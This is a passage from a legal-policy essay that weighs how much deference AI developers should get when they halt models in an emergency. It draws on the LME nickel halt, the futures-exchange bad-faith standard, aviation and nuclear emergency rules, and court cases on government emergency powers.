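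The Hong Kong team had widened the bands far beyond their original settings before switching them off. Even the wider bands had kept nickel from moving more than $6,000 an hour. Without them, the price rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes. If they had stayed on, the price could have reached only about $73,000 by seven o'clock, instead of the roughly $80,000 that LME Clear used in its calculation. Working bands would have prevented the peak above $100,000, but the exchange might still have needed to halt trading. The FCA claimed only that switching off the bands let the price rise much faster, and it identified trading outside the exchange as the largest cause of the volatility.

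Senior managers learned around March 9 that the bands had been off. The FCA asked about the bands on April 6, but the LME did not disclose the suspension until May 19. The FCA attributed the late disclosure to how few people outside the operations team understood how the bands worked, and did not think the LME had meant to mislead it.

The FCA started the fine at about £14.7 million, which was 10 percent of the revenue from metal contracts on the electronic platform. It then deducted 10 percent because the LME's improvements since the crisis outweighed its late disclosure, and another 30 percent because the LME settled early. The FCA found that the LME had not profited from its failings or acted deliberately or recklessly.

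### Judging the decision and judging the preparation

The two reviews treated Chamberlain's ignorance of the price bands differently. Males thought it was irrelevant, because the market was disorderly whether the bands were on or off. The FCA saw it as a sign that the exchange's controls had failed, because the only people who could stop the market had not been told about a serious decision by junior staff. OpenAI similarly failed to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

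The courts and the FCA also understood the bands differently. Males described them as a check that a trader meant to place an order. The FCA found that the LME had treated them this way in practice, but that the law also required a brake on sudden price movements, whatever their cause. A court that relies on a company's account of its own controls may therefore miss a weakness that an inspector would find. Here, the difference probably would not have changed the ruling on the cancellation.

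Keeping the two judgments separate avoids two bad incentives. If poor preparation made a halt unlawful, an unprepared company would have an extra reason to keep a dangerous system running. If a justified halt excused poor preparation, the company would have less reason to train its staff. The LME's treatment created neither incentive, because the exchange's sensible decision stood and it was still penalised for the earlier failures.

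One objection is that the exchange helped create the urgency it later relied on in court. On Monday some of its managers doubted that sanctions explained the price, and on Tuesday Chamberlain thought the market was disorderly almost two and a half hours before trading stopped. Elliott was still making trades at 08:07. If the exchange had stopped trading earlier, it would have had fewer trades to cancel and more time to hear from sellers. But neither claimant asked the courts to rule on the delay, and the FCA did not list Monday's decision to keep trading among the exchange's failings.

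A second objection is that the exchange owed the fine to the FCA, not to the traders who bore the loss, and that it came to less than 5 percent of what Elliott claimed. This is easier to accept for Elliott than for many other victims, because Elliott's profits that morning came from the disorder. A hospital that loses its patient-sorting model gains nothing from the fault that led to the halt. If the developer's poor preparation made the interruption worse, the hospital would have a much stronger claim to compensation for that part of its loss, even if the halt was justified.

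### What would carry over to an AI developer

An AI developer could fairly ask a reviewer to judge it as the courts judged Chamberlain, on what it knew at the time and how much it could have found out before acting. If passwords have been stolen and it faces a two-hour deadline, for example, it shouldn't have to establish the cause before cutting off its agents.

A developer could also copy the order of the exchange's decisions. The LME stopped trading first, warned everyone that it might undo earlier trades, and took almost four more hours to decide whether to do so. A developer could halt its agents within minutes but take longer over steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the agents' work or undoing payments they have made. Customers would then have time to object, provided the developer gave all of them a way to do so. The executives' list of options let the court see why they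 had rejected the milder measures, so it is also worth copying, with proper notes added.

Much of the LME's legal position would not apply to an AI developer. The law required the LME to keep an orderly market and to have the power to cancel trades, whereas a developer that switches off a commercial model usually acts only under a contract. Its customers probably could not seek judicial review and would have to sue under the contract, where English law limits how a company may use a discretion. The developer might therefore face less scrutiny of its reasoning than the LME did, but it would lack the exchange's statutory immunity and might have to pay more if it lost.

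The judges could also measure the exchange's decision against its rules and duties. No statute defined an orderly market, but Chamberlain's understanding of one matched published guidance from an international body of securities regulators and a definition from the American exchange Nasdaq. LME Clear had a legal duty to hold enough collateral, and its staff could calculate the shortfall in dollars. A developer that fears its agents will misuse passwords may have no comparable figure and no accepted definition of a dangerous model. A judge who gave it the same latitude would be relying much more heavily on the developer's word.

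The largest difference between the exchange's case and OpenAI's is the regulator. The FCA interviewed staff, read internal messages, reconstructed the night almost minute by minute and then imposed a fine. The courts could leave the exchange's preparation aside because the FCA had the power to examine it. METR and Redwood had some of the same access at OpenAI, but they could not judge its safeguards or impose a penalty.

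## Futures exchanges, aircraft captains and nuclear plants: leeway written into rules

The London Metal Exchange had to persuade judges after the event that its executives deserved some latitude. US law gives futures exchanges, aircraft captains and nuclear plant operators some latitude in advance. Each may act first in an emergency and answer for it later, though to different people and for different failings.

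The rule for futures exchanges limits when their customers can win damages from them. A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and an exchange that suspends trading in an emergency can cost one side a lot of money. Under section 22(b) of the Commodity Exchange Act, a trader who sues must prove that the exchange acted "in bad faith in failing to take action or in taking such action", and that this caused the loss. The same test protects the exchange's officers, board members and employees. Congress applied it to claims arising on or after January 11, 1983. According to the notes in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, an amendment in 2000 changed the names of the organizations covered but did not change the test.

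The section doesn't define bad faith. The leading definition comes from *Sam Wong & Son, Inc. v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), a ruling on potato futures by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court.

### An all-night meeting about potatoes

In 1979 the New York Mercantile Exchange ran a market in contracts for Maine potatoes. A seller had to deliver 50,000 pounds that passed inspection twice, first in Maine and then at a wholesale market in the Bronx. On average about 15 percent of loads failed in New York, but 29 of 32 failed in the week of March 5. Potatoes for immediate sale in the Bronx stayed at $5.85 per hundred pounds, but the contract for April delivery rose from $6.30 to $7.60 in four trading days. The exchange feared that its prices no longer reflected what potatoes were worth.

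Eleven of its fifteen governors met from 9:15 on Thursday evening, March 8, until 4:30 the next morning. They suspended trading in the April and May contracts and closed out every open position at that day's price. Trading in the March contract had already ended, but some sellers still owed potatoes. The governors gave them two more days to deliver and excused them from default if they still couldn't. Three outside experts later set the settlement price for those contracts at the late-February level.

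Two traders sued, for opposite reasons. Sam Wong & Son had agreed to sell potatoes at fixed prices, to protect itself against a drop in their price. It said the exchange should have acted months earlier, because 15 of 50 loads had failed inspection in November. Anthony Spinale, who owned a large produce-packing firm, had suspected the crop was poor and bought contracts that fall. By March 8 he apparently held all 66 open March contracts and about half of the April ones. He complained that the exchange had intervened too drastically and wiped out profits he was about to make.

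Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the appeals court, rejected Wong's claim. The exchange had looked into the November failures, asked the Department of Agriculture about them and concluded that the problem would probably pass. It might have investigated more thoroughly, but Wong had not alleged any ulterior motive for waiting, and carelessness alone does not amount to bad faith. Friendly saw no reason to hold an exchange to a stricter standard when it fails to act than when it acts. Section 22(b) therefore protects an exchange that acts in good faith, whether it closes a disorderly market or leaves it open. The same wording in an AI law would also cover a developer's good-faith failure to halt a system.

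### What a plaintiff must show about motive

Spinale's claim was harder, because the governors could have had mixed motives. Friendly wrote that a trader must allege that self-interest, or another motive unrelated to regulating the market, was "the sole or the dominant reason" for the decision. A suit that alleges this can proceed even if the decision itself was within the bounds of reason. But governors who sincerely and rationally believed they were serving the public aren't liable merely because they also profited or hurt someone they disliked.

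Friendly then suggested a way for courts to weigh the evidence, borrowed from cases about workers fired for supporting a union. The trader must first show that the improper motive was a substantial or motivating factor. If the trader does, the burden moves to the exchange, which escapes liability by proving that it would probably have done the same thing anyway because it reasonably believed the public interest required it.

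In the two-hour case of the copied passwords, the manager's message about escaping an unprofitable contract might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. The company could then easily show that it would have halted the model that morning anyway, but would find it much harder to show that it would have kept it halted for the last three days.

A trader can also argue that a decision was too irrational to be honest. Friendly called having some basis in reason "only a minimal requirement", so an exchange doesn't have to show that it chose the best response.

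Spinale had some evidence that governors were hostile to him. One of them, Sam Fishberg, had taken him aside that week and told him that his insistence on delivery threatened everything the exchange had done to build up trading. Spinale's broker swore that several governors had complained to him too. The trial judge thought the governors were entitled to worry about a trader's greed in a crisis. Friendly disagreed, writing that "[t]he Exchange is not a social club." In his view, Spinale had broken no rule and had judged the crop better than the sellers had.

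Friendly said he would readily have upheld a judgment for the exchange if a full trial had produced only the evidence in front of him. But the trial judge had ended the case before Spinale could question the governors, and the minutes of their seven-hour meeting contained little detail. The court sent the case back so that Spinale could ask what interests the governors had, what they had said that night, and why they had included the March contract in the emergency.

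Even under a standard that favors the defendant so heavily, a plaintiff can therefore force the defendant to open its records if he already has some sign of a bad motive. Spinale had such a sign because he and the governors worked on the same trading floor. A hospital has no such contact with the engineers who switch off its model, so it might never learn enough to start asking questions.

### Silver, 1979–1980

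Exchange boards are unusually open to accusations of self-dealing, because Congress left much of the regulation of futures markets to people who trade in them. In 1980, 22 of the 24 members of the board of Commodity Exchange, Inc. (Comex) worked in the commodities business. The price of silver had been about $6 an ounce for years, but it rose to $18 by the end of September 1979 and to about $50 in mid-January 1980. Traders who had promised to sell silver accused three brothers from the Hunt family of Texas, and several others, of conspiring to drive up the price.

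On January 7, Comex voted 18 to none, with two abstentions, to limit the number of silver contracts that anyone could hold. On January 21 it voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to ban all trades except those that closed existing contracts. Both measures hurt people who had bet on a rising price and helped those who had bet on a fall. Silver dropped to $35 by early March and to as little as $10 by the end of the month.

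David Bishop, who held contracts to buy silver, sued Comex along with several governors and their firms. Lasker (1983), in *Bishop v. Commodity Exchange, Inc*, was the first judge to work out what such a plaintiff must allege. Bishop's original complaint left open the possibility that the governors had meant to serve the public and had profited only incidentally. Lasker let an amended complaint proceed because it alleged that the governors had acted mainly out of self-interest. Friendly adopted much the same distinction in the potato case.

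Five years later, Lasker (1988) set out the governors' interests and votes in *Minpeco, SA v. Hunt*, a suit by traders on the other side of the market. Two of the governors whom Bishop had sued, Moses Marx and Irving Redel, were affiliated with trading companies that mostly stood to gain from lower silver prices. Both voted for the limits and for the ban on new contracts. An emergency power lets people with a stake in the market move it with a vote and describe the vote as protection.

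The votes alone don't prove that either man took the opportunity. Charles Mattey of the brokerage Bache had the opposite interest, because he earned most of his income from commissions on silver trades by customers related to the Hunts, who had bet on higher prices. He still voted for the January 7 limits, and nobody voted against either measure. Self-interest is a poor explanation for a decision supported both by people who stand to gain and by people who stand to lose. This evidence is stronger for the limits than for the ban, because Mattey was absent from the January 21 vote on the ban and five of the fifteen governors present abstained.

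The plaintiffs in the 1988 case, who included the Peruvian minerals company Minpeco, said Comex had acted too late and done too little. They alleged that 13 of the 24 governors had conflicts of interest that kept the board "talking but not acting". After five years of evidence-gathering, Lasker gave judgment for Comex without a trial. He held that, besides a conflict of interest, the plaintiffs had to show that it had changed how governors voted and that those votes had tainted the board's decision as a whole. Twenty-one governors swore that they had voted for the public's benefit, and Lasker found nothing in the records to contradict them.

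He relied partly on a 716-page report on the crisis, produced in 1985 by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures exchanges. The staff thought that Comex had spent too long trying to persuade large traders to reduce their positions, but that its approach had a reasonable basis. Lasker treated the report as the view of an expert outsider. It was a little less independent than that, because the staff were partly judging a policy that their own agency had already approved. The agency had been in regular contact with Comex throughout the crisis, and two CFTC commissioners had praised the board at the time.

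Lasker also observed that traders on both sides had sued exchanges over their response to the crisis, and he took this as a sign of how badly the exchanges needed a protective standard. The suits do show that any decision in a crisis will anger somebody. They are weaker evidence of whether the exchanges were impartial, since a board could favor buyers by delaying in October and sellers by acting in January.

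Bache had lent the Hunts large sums against their silver. Toward the end of the crisis, on March 26, it asked the Comex board not to open the silver market the next day, and it asked again in the morning, according to a government staff report held by the SEC Historical Society. Bache may have feared a wider collapse, but a halt would also have protected its loans from a falling price. Trading went ahead, and the price fell sharply.

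### Notice to the regulator and abstention

A bad-faith test works better if someone else sees the decision while memories are fresh. In 1979 a futures exchange could adopt an emergency rule by a two-thirds vote if it told the CFTC by the fastest available means. The governors in the potato case notified the agency on the morning their meeting ended and sent a written explanation ten days later. The agency could overturn or change the decision, but its staff reviewed it and recommended leaving it unchanged.

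As of August 17, 2026, eCFR's *Self-certification of rules* requires an exchange to file an emergency rule with the CFTC before putting it into effect, if that is practicable. Otherwise, the exchange must file as early as possible, and no more than 24 hours after the rule takes effect. It must explain the rule's purpose and effect, and either summarize any substantive objections from board members, exchange members or traders that it did not accept or state that there were none.

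The duty to report objections is a safeguard that AI developers could adopt with little effort and without waiting for a law. One potato governor voted against both measures on the March contract, the part of the decision that Friendly later found most in need of explanation. A regulator who had read that governor's reasons the next day would have known to examine those measures first.

The potato governors handled their conflicts of interest informally. Each said he had no personal position in the contracts, some disclosed that their firms or customers did, and each decided for himself whether he could vote impartially. The CFTC set stricter requirements in a regulation published in January 1999. Its *Final Rulemaking Concerning Voting by Interested Members of Self-Regulatory Organization Governing Boards* explains that the regulation carried out a law Congress had passed in 1992.

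The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Voting by interested members of self-regulatory organization governing boards and various committees*, bars a board member from discussing or voting on an emergency measure if he knows he has "a direct and substantial financial interest" in the result. Before the meeting, he must disclose the positions he knows about, including his own, his firm's and its customers'. The exchange must check these against its own records as far as time allows. It may let a conflicted member join the discussion if it needs him for a quorum or for his expertise, but he still can't vote. The minutes must record who stepped aside, any reason they gave, and which positions the exchange reviewed.

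The regulation was still in the federal code in May 2025, but other provisions may exempt today's exchanges from it, so it is safer to treat it as a model than as a rule that binds them. The silver crisis also shows a gap in the regulation, which defines a financial interest by a person's trading positions. Mattey had no positions of his own, and his interest lay in his commissions. The exchange would have had to look at the positions of Bache's customers, and even those would not have shown how much of his income depended on them.

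An AI developer would have trouble adopting the rule as written, because nearly everyone senior enough to halt a model owns shares in the company. If they all stepped aside, almost nobody would be left to decide. The company could instead exclude people with a particular stake in the affected customer, such as a manager who wants to escape its contract or the head of a product that competes with it. It could still ask them for facts, as the exchange could ask a conflicted expert.

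### Aircraft captains

Federal aviation regulations have long made the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft (14 CFR 91.3). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", but must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it asks for one.

The quoted words contain a form of proportionality. A captain with smoke in the cabin may exceed the 250-knot speed limit that normally applies below 10,000 feet, but only while the emergency requires speed. Once the smoke has cleared and everyone is safe, the permission ends without a hearing or an expiry date.

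An additional rule for airline captains gives more weight to their own judgment. In an emergency that calls for an immediate decision, they may take any action they consider necessary. In exchange, they must report any departure from the rules within ten days of returning to their home base, whether or not anyone asks.

A pilot who breaks a rule without a good excuse may have his license suspended. He can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, where he must prove that there was an emergency. The Board has generally rejected that defense when the pilot's own carelessness created the emergency.

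Suppose a pilot takes off with too little fuel despite a forecast of strong headwinds. Two hours later his tanks are almost empty, so he descends through cloud that he isn't qualified to fly in and lands on a closed runway. The emergency is real by then, and landing is probably the safest choice he has left. The FAA could still penalize him for the descent and the landing, as well as for taking off with too little fuel, because his own planning left him no lawful way to land. The emergency would have excused the same descent and landing if a hidden leak had drained the tanks.

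This looks harsh, since it punishes the pilot for a sensible decision. It probably does little harm in aviation, because the pilot is on board and will land the plane whatever happens to his license. An AI developer's executives don't face physical danger from their own model, so the threat of losing legal protection might well deter them from halting it. It makes more sense to penalize their carelessness separately, as the Financial Conduct Authority did with the nickel exchange.

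Refusing to excuse a self-made emergency is easier to defend when someone creates the danger in order to use emergency powers. A developer might disable a safeguard on one customer's account, wait for the model to misbehave, and then cite the misbehavior as grounds for cutting the customer off. But that developer would already fail a test of good faith, because it was never trying to protect anyone.

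### Nuclear plant operators

A nuclear plant's license includes detailed technical specifications, such as which pumps must be ready for use and what to do if one fails. Because these specifications can't cover every accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a plant take reasonable action that breaks a license condition in an emergency. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

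The requirement that an alternative be immediately apparent protects operators from being judged in hindsight. If engineers discover a week later that a permitted sequence of valves would have worked as well, the operators haven't broken the rule, as long as nobody in their position would have seen it at the time. The executives of the London Metal Exchange had to argue this kind of point in court, whereas for nuclear operators it is written into the rule.

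Nuclear plant operators don't get complete freedom, because their actions must also be reasonable. An operator who panics and opens the wrong valve could fail that requirement despite acting in good faith.

Paragraph (y) of the same regulation requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action before anyone at an operating plant takes it. A senior operator is someone the NRC has examined and licensed to direct work in the control room. This requirement lets staff act overnight without consulting the chief executive, and it prevents an unlicensed executive from ordering the departure alone. At the nickel exchange, by contrast, nobody on duty overnight had the authority to suspend the market.

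The plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour, unless it has already reported the event by declaring an emergency. A written report follows within 60 days. The first report gives the NRC a chance to advise or object while the emergency continues. With a 24-hour deadline, the report would usually come too late for that.

The paragraph's wording doesn't exclude emergencies the company caused. If neglected maintenance causes a pump to fail, the operators may still do what is needed to keep the reactor cool, and the NRC can penalize the neglect as a separate breach. This leeway suits a reactor, which stays dangerous after shutdown because it keeps producing heat. Operators may need to break a rule to keep equipment running. Some AI systems could raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A hospital that has sent its backup staff home might be safer with a restricted model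 than with none, but a rule that protected only full halts would push the developer to shut the model off anyway.

### How the three rules compare

| | Futures exchange | Aircraft captain | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In the board's opinion, an event threatens orderly trading and requires immediate action | An in-flight emergency requires immediate action | The public needs immediate protection, and no adequate permitted action is apparent |
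| Decision-maker | The governing board | The pilot in command | The plant, with at least a licensed senior operator's approval |
| Report | To the CFTC beforehand if practicable, otherwise within 24 hours | To the FAA if it asks; airline captains must report without being asked | To the NRC within an hour, then in writing |
| Loss of protection | Bad faith, which a decision with no basis in reason may show | Going further than the emergency requires, or carelessly causing it | Acting unreasonably, overlooking an apparent permitted action, or acting without approval |

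The protections also differ in kind. The aviation and nuclear rules excuse a breach of the regulator's requirements but don't guarantee protection from lawsuits by injured passengers or neighbors. Section 22(b) limits lawsuits by traders, but the CFTC can still reverse the exchange's decision. An AI developer facing claims from a hospital and a bank would want protection like the exchange's. It would need an exception like those in the aviation and nuclear rules only if stopping a danger meant breaking a safety regulation.

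The exchange has the loosest trigger and the easiest standard to meet, although its board members are the most likely of the three to have a financial stake in the decision. Congress could accept this partly because the CFTC supervises exchanges closely, learns of an emergency rule within a day and can intervene. The CFTC also had enough staff to spend years investigating what each governor had owned during the silver crisis. AI developers have a similar financial interest in their decisions to halt, but no American agency yet has comparable powers over those decisions. If Congress gave developers the exchange's protection without such an agency, a customer who suspected a pretext would have to prove it alone.

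## Courts and government emergency orders

American judges largely worked out for themselves how much leeway to give governments that restrict people's rights in an emergency, whereas Congress and federal agencies decided in advance how much exchanges, captains and nuclear operators would get. An AI developer asking for deference would naturally cite these judges' rulings, in which they explain at length why a court might accept an emergency decision it would not have made. The rulings also include the best-known case of judges accepting an emergency decision they should have rejected.

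### Smallpox in Cambridge

On February 27, 1902, with smallpox spreading, the board of health of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered all residents to be vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. State law allowed local boards to do this if they thought it necessary for public health, and set a $5 fine for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson refused. At his trial he offered to prove that vaccination could cause serious harm and had made him very ill as a child. The judge excluded the evidence, and the jury convicted him.

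In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a man's conviction for refusing a smallpox vaccination required by the local health board. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that judges could strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to protecting health, or if it invaded constitutional rights "beyond all question". He added that a minority could not defy authorities "acting in good faith for all, under the legislative sanction of the State". Harlan therefore relied on the board's good faith and also on the fact that it acted for the whole community, under a power that elected legislators had given it.

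Harlan wrote that judges could still protect people if officials went far beyond what public safety required. He also doubted that the law would apply to an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous, but Jacobson had not offered to prove that he was such a person.

Some later courts treated *Jacobson* as a special, looser test for emergencies. In April 2020 a federal appeals court relied on it to let Texas postpone most abortions under a pandemic ban on nonessential surgery. That reading gives the case too much weight. Harlan took his test from cases about ordinary regulation, including a state ban on alcohol, and never said that an epidemic suspended the usual rules. The legislature had also chosen between competing medical theories before the Cambridge board acted, so Harlan was not reviewing a choice made in a few hours.

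### Korematsu and the unchecked claim of necessity

In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude people from military areas. General John DeWitt used this power to order everyone of Japanese ancestry out of much of the West Coast. The government sent more than 110,000 people to camps, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, stayed at home, and a court convicted him of disobeying the order.

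The Supreme Court upheld Korematsu's conviction in 1944 by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that restrictions on a single racial group called for "the most rigid scrutiny", which should have been much harder to satisfy than Harlan's test. But he accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order.

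The evidence for the army's claim was also unsound. DeWitt had reported that people on shore were signaling to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had found no basis for this, and government lawyers knew it but didn't tell the Court plainly. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court called the ruling "gravely wrong the day it was decided". *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* (Tyler, 2023), a history of such cases, quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's less hopeful 2014 remark that you are "kidding yourself" if you think it won't happen again.

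Justice Black's strict test did not help Korematsu because nobody checked the facts. The same could happen with an AI halt. If a judge announces a demanding standard but accepts the company's account of its logs without checking it, the customer is no better off than under a lenient standard.

### Two rulings on worship during the pandemic

In May 2020 California limited religious services to 100 people or a quarter of a building's capacity, whichever was lower. The South Bay United Pentecostal Church asked the Supreme Court to block the limit in time for Pentecost Sunday. On May 29 the Court refused by five votes to four, according to WNYC's *Supreme Court Rejects Church's Challenge To California's Coronavirus Rules* (2020).

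In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), the Supreme Court majority gave no joint explanation, but Chief Justice John Roberts gave his own. He compared church services with lectures, concerts and films, which also seat people close together for a long time and which California restricted at least as severely. He thought grocery stores and banks were different because customers neither gather in large groups nor stay long.

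Roberts then explained why judges should leave such choices to state officials. Unlike federal judges, officials are accountable to voters. Judges also lack expertise in public health, and officials acting amid medical uncertainty need "especially broad" latitude. Finally, the church had to show that its rights were "indisputably clear" because it wanted an injunction before the courts had fully considered its case, while officials were still responding to changing facts.

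Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by two other justices. He agreed that a state has substantial room to draw lines in an emergency. But factories, supermarkets and hair salons faced no 25 percent cap, and the church had offered to follow the same distancing and hygiene rules as those businesses.

That fall Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York imposed much tighter limits. He capped attendance at religious services at ten people in areas he designated as red zones and at 25 in orange zones. Businesses he classed as essential, including campgrounds and acupuncture clinics, could admit as many people as they liked. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organization, sued. On November 25 the Court blocked the limits, again by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo*, 2020).

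In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Supreme Court majority held that New York had singled out houses of worship for harsh treatment, so the state had to show that its attendance limits were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority accepted that controlling the virus was a compelling interest but found the limits stricter than necessary. The applicants had held services for months without an outbreak. Almost all of the 26 affected Catholic churches could seat at least 500 people, and the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building. The majority said judges should respect public health experts, but that the Constitution "cannot be put away and forgotten" even in a pandemic.

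Justice Stephen Breyer stressed the need for speed in his dissent. New infections in the state had risen from about 700 a day at the end of the summer to more than 4,800, and he thought officials could respond faster than a court that hears no witnesses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that judges "play a deadly game" when they second-guess health officials. She added that New York had closed cinemas and concert halls, so it had treated worship better than the activities most like it. Much of the disagreement was about whether a church service is more like a concert or a shopping trip. If a developer cuts off some customers but not others, it could face a similar argument about which customers are alike.

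By the time of the ruling, Cuomo had moved the applicants' neighborhoods into a milder category, so the limits no longer applied to them. The dissenters would have waited to see whether he reinstated the limits. The majority ruled anyway because he had changed the zones eight times in about a month, and another change could keep people from worship before a court could respond. A company could similarly avoid a ruling by restoring service just before a hearing while keeping the power to halt it again.

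### Why the result changed

Justice Neil Gorsuch attributed the change to the passage of time. In his view, Roberts had deferred in May because the emergency was new and little was known about the disease, and by November that reason had "expired according to its own terms". This makes sense as a principle, because officials have to guess which gatherings are dangerous three months into a pandemic, but by the ninth month they should have evidence and time to fit their rules to it.

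But time doesn't explain the votes. Gorsuch himself had sided with the church in May, when the emergency was new, and he called Roberts's opinion "mistaken from the start". The four justices who wanted to block California's limit in May all voted to block New York's in November, and the four remaining members of the May majority voted against blocking either one. Between the two rulings, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021), published in The Regulatory Review, notes that some commentators thought this made the difference, and going by the vote count, they were right.

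New York's limits were also much stricter than California's, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of time. Roberts agreed that they seemed "unduly restrictive", but dissented because the applicants were no longer under them. His vote changed in February 2021, when South Bay returned to challenge a ban on indoor services in California's worst-affected areas. He again wrote that judges owe "significant deference" to accountable officials, but he voted with the Supreme Court majority to lift the ban and leave a ban on indoor singing in place. By then both the emergency and the restriction were different, so his change of vote doesn't show that time alone made him less deferential.

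Justice Samuel Alito proposed the clearest version of deference that weakens with time. He would have let California keep its remaining limits on worship for 30 days, then lose them unless it clearly showed that nothing milder would work as well. The expiry dates now proposed for AI orders would work in much the same way. In the two-hour case of the copied passwords, a similar rule would let the company halt its model on suspicion but require it to produce its investigators' findings to keep the model off.

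### The academic argument over deference

Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, give the fullest defense of deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that governments always trade liberty against security, and that an emergency reasonably changes the balance. In their view, the executive has better information than judges and can act quickly and in secret, while judges who try to correct its mistakes will cause delay and make mistakes of their own.

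Critics often reply that frightened officials overreact and that emergency powers outlive the emergency. Posner and Vermeule answer that fear can also make people pay attention, that judges feel it too, and that governments have often given up emergency powers once a danger passed. They could add that one ruling, even one as bad as *Korematsu*, doesn't show that judges would do better across emergencies as a whole.

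Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck, also law professors, argued in 2020 against suspending ordinary review during the pandemic. According to passages quoted in Hot Air's *Why didn't COVID kill the Constitution?* (2021), they thought the case for suspension assumed a short crisis and was "ill-suited for long-term and open-ended emergencies". They also thought suspension was unnecessary, because most constitutional tests already let governments impose tighter restrictions when the need is greater. They added that independent courts may be the only institution able to push back when elected officials overreach. In a longer extract in *John Marshall Harlan, Associate Justice* (2020), they cite another law professor, Ilya Somin, who argued that normal review makes it harder to use an emergency as a pretext.

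The two sides are closer than they appear. Wiley and Vladeck didn't want judges to ignore expertise or urgency, and an ordinary test can take account of both. Tyler takes a similar view, welcoming the use of normal standards in some of the pandemic cases but criticizing the Court's inconsistency. The main disagreement is over whether judges can learn enough, soon enough, to tell a necessary measure from an unnecessary one. In the first hours of a crisis they usually can't, and Posner and Vermeule have the stronger argument. As weeks pass, judges can hear witnesses and demand documents, which greatly reduces the government's information advantage. *Korematsu* is a problem for Posner and Vermeule at any stage, because a government that knows more than the court can also mislead it.

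### Troops in Los Angeles

On June 6, 2025, protesters in Los Angeles threw concrete at federal officers and used dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal building. The next day President Trump invoked a statute that lets the president take command of a state's National Guard, and his administration soon called up 4,000 California troops for 60 days. The statute applies if there is an invasion, a rebellion or the danger of one, or if the president cannot enforce the law "with the regular forces". California sued, and a trial judge blocked the deployment on June 12.

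A week later, in the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three appeals judges stayed that order. They rejected the government's claim that no court could review the president's decision, but said that review must be "highly deferential". Under this standard, they considered only whether the president's view of the facts and the law fell within a "range of honest judgment", and they found that it probably did because of the violence. A judge of the Ninth Circuit (2025) later urged the court to rethink the standard.

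Other judges soon relied on the ruling. That fall, a different panel let a deployment to Portland, Oregon, proceed. The panel relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). As in *Korematsu*, judges deferred to a factual claim that only the government could check.

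On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three not to allow a National Guard deployment to Chicago (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025). The majority concluded that "regular forces" in the statute Trump invoked probably means the U.S. military. On that reading, the president probably can't use the statute merely because civilian officers are overwhelmed.

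In the latest ruling in the case, on October 23, 2026, the same three judges who had granted the stay held by two votes to one that the Los Angeles deployment had been unlawful. The majority found that the claim of a rebellion was outside even the range of honest judgment, because a rebellion means a violent, armed and organized uprising against the government as a whole. The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled, since the administration wanted to drop its appeal, according to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

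This reversal came from the same judges, considering the same events of June 2025. The main difference was legal, because judges decide for themselves what a statute means even when they defer to someone else about the facts. A judge reviewing an AI halt could likewise accept the engineers' estimate of the danger but decide independently whether it counts as an "emergency" under the contract.

California won the fuller ruling about ten months after the troops had left Los Angeles, so the brief, deferential ruling of June 2025 decided what happened in the city. A hospital that fails to get an early injunction against a halt could likewise win only after the halt has ended.

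### Which reasons apply to a company

Some of the judges' reasons apply to a developer at least as well as to a governor. The developer's engineers usually know more about the model than any judge does. In *Cuomo*, Breyer described officials who had to act at once on limited information while circumstances kept changing. The company with stolen passwords was in much the same position at 11:40 in the morning. Judges also have good reason to be cautious about ordering a model back on before they understand the danger.

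Roberts, however, tied expertise to accountability. Californians who disliked the limits on worship could vote against the governor, but patients can't vote out a developer's chief executive. Customers can switch suppliers, and the fear of losing them does discipline a company. But those who need reliable service may leave as readily after a justified halt as after an unjustified one, so this pressure does little to improve the company's judgment about when to halt.

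A developer also lacks a government's responsibility for public safety. Harlan said that a legislature could not properly abandon its duty to guard public health. A company may have legal duties to make its products safe, but its directors are supposed to act in the company's interest rather than "for all".

Roberts was reluctant to let an "unelected federal judiciary" overrule officials whom voters had chosen. This reason for deference also does not apply to developers, because a judge who rules against one overrides no voter's choice. Legislators could partly fill this gap by authorizing developers to halt their systems in defined emergencies and having an agency supervise them. Developers would then have something like the "legislative sanction" behind the Cambridge board and the statutory duties of the London Metal Exchange.

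Without such a law, a developer's claim to deference rests on what its engineers know and how little time they have. Both reasons weaken as investigators establish the facts, so the claim could end within days. An elected government keeps some claim to deference even in the ninth month of an emergency, because it still answers to voters.

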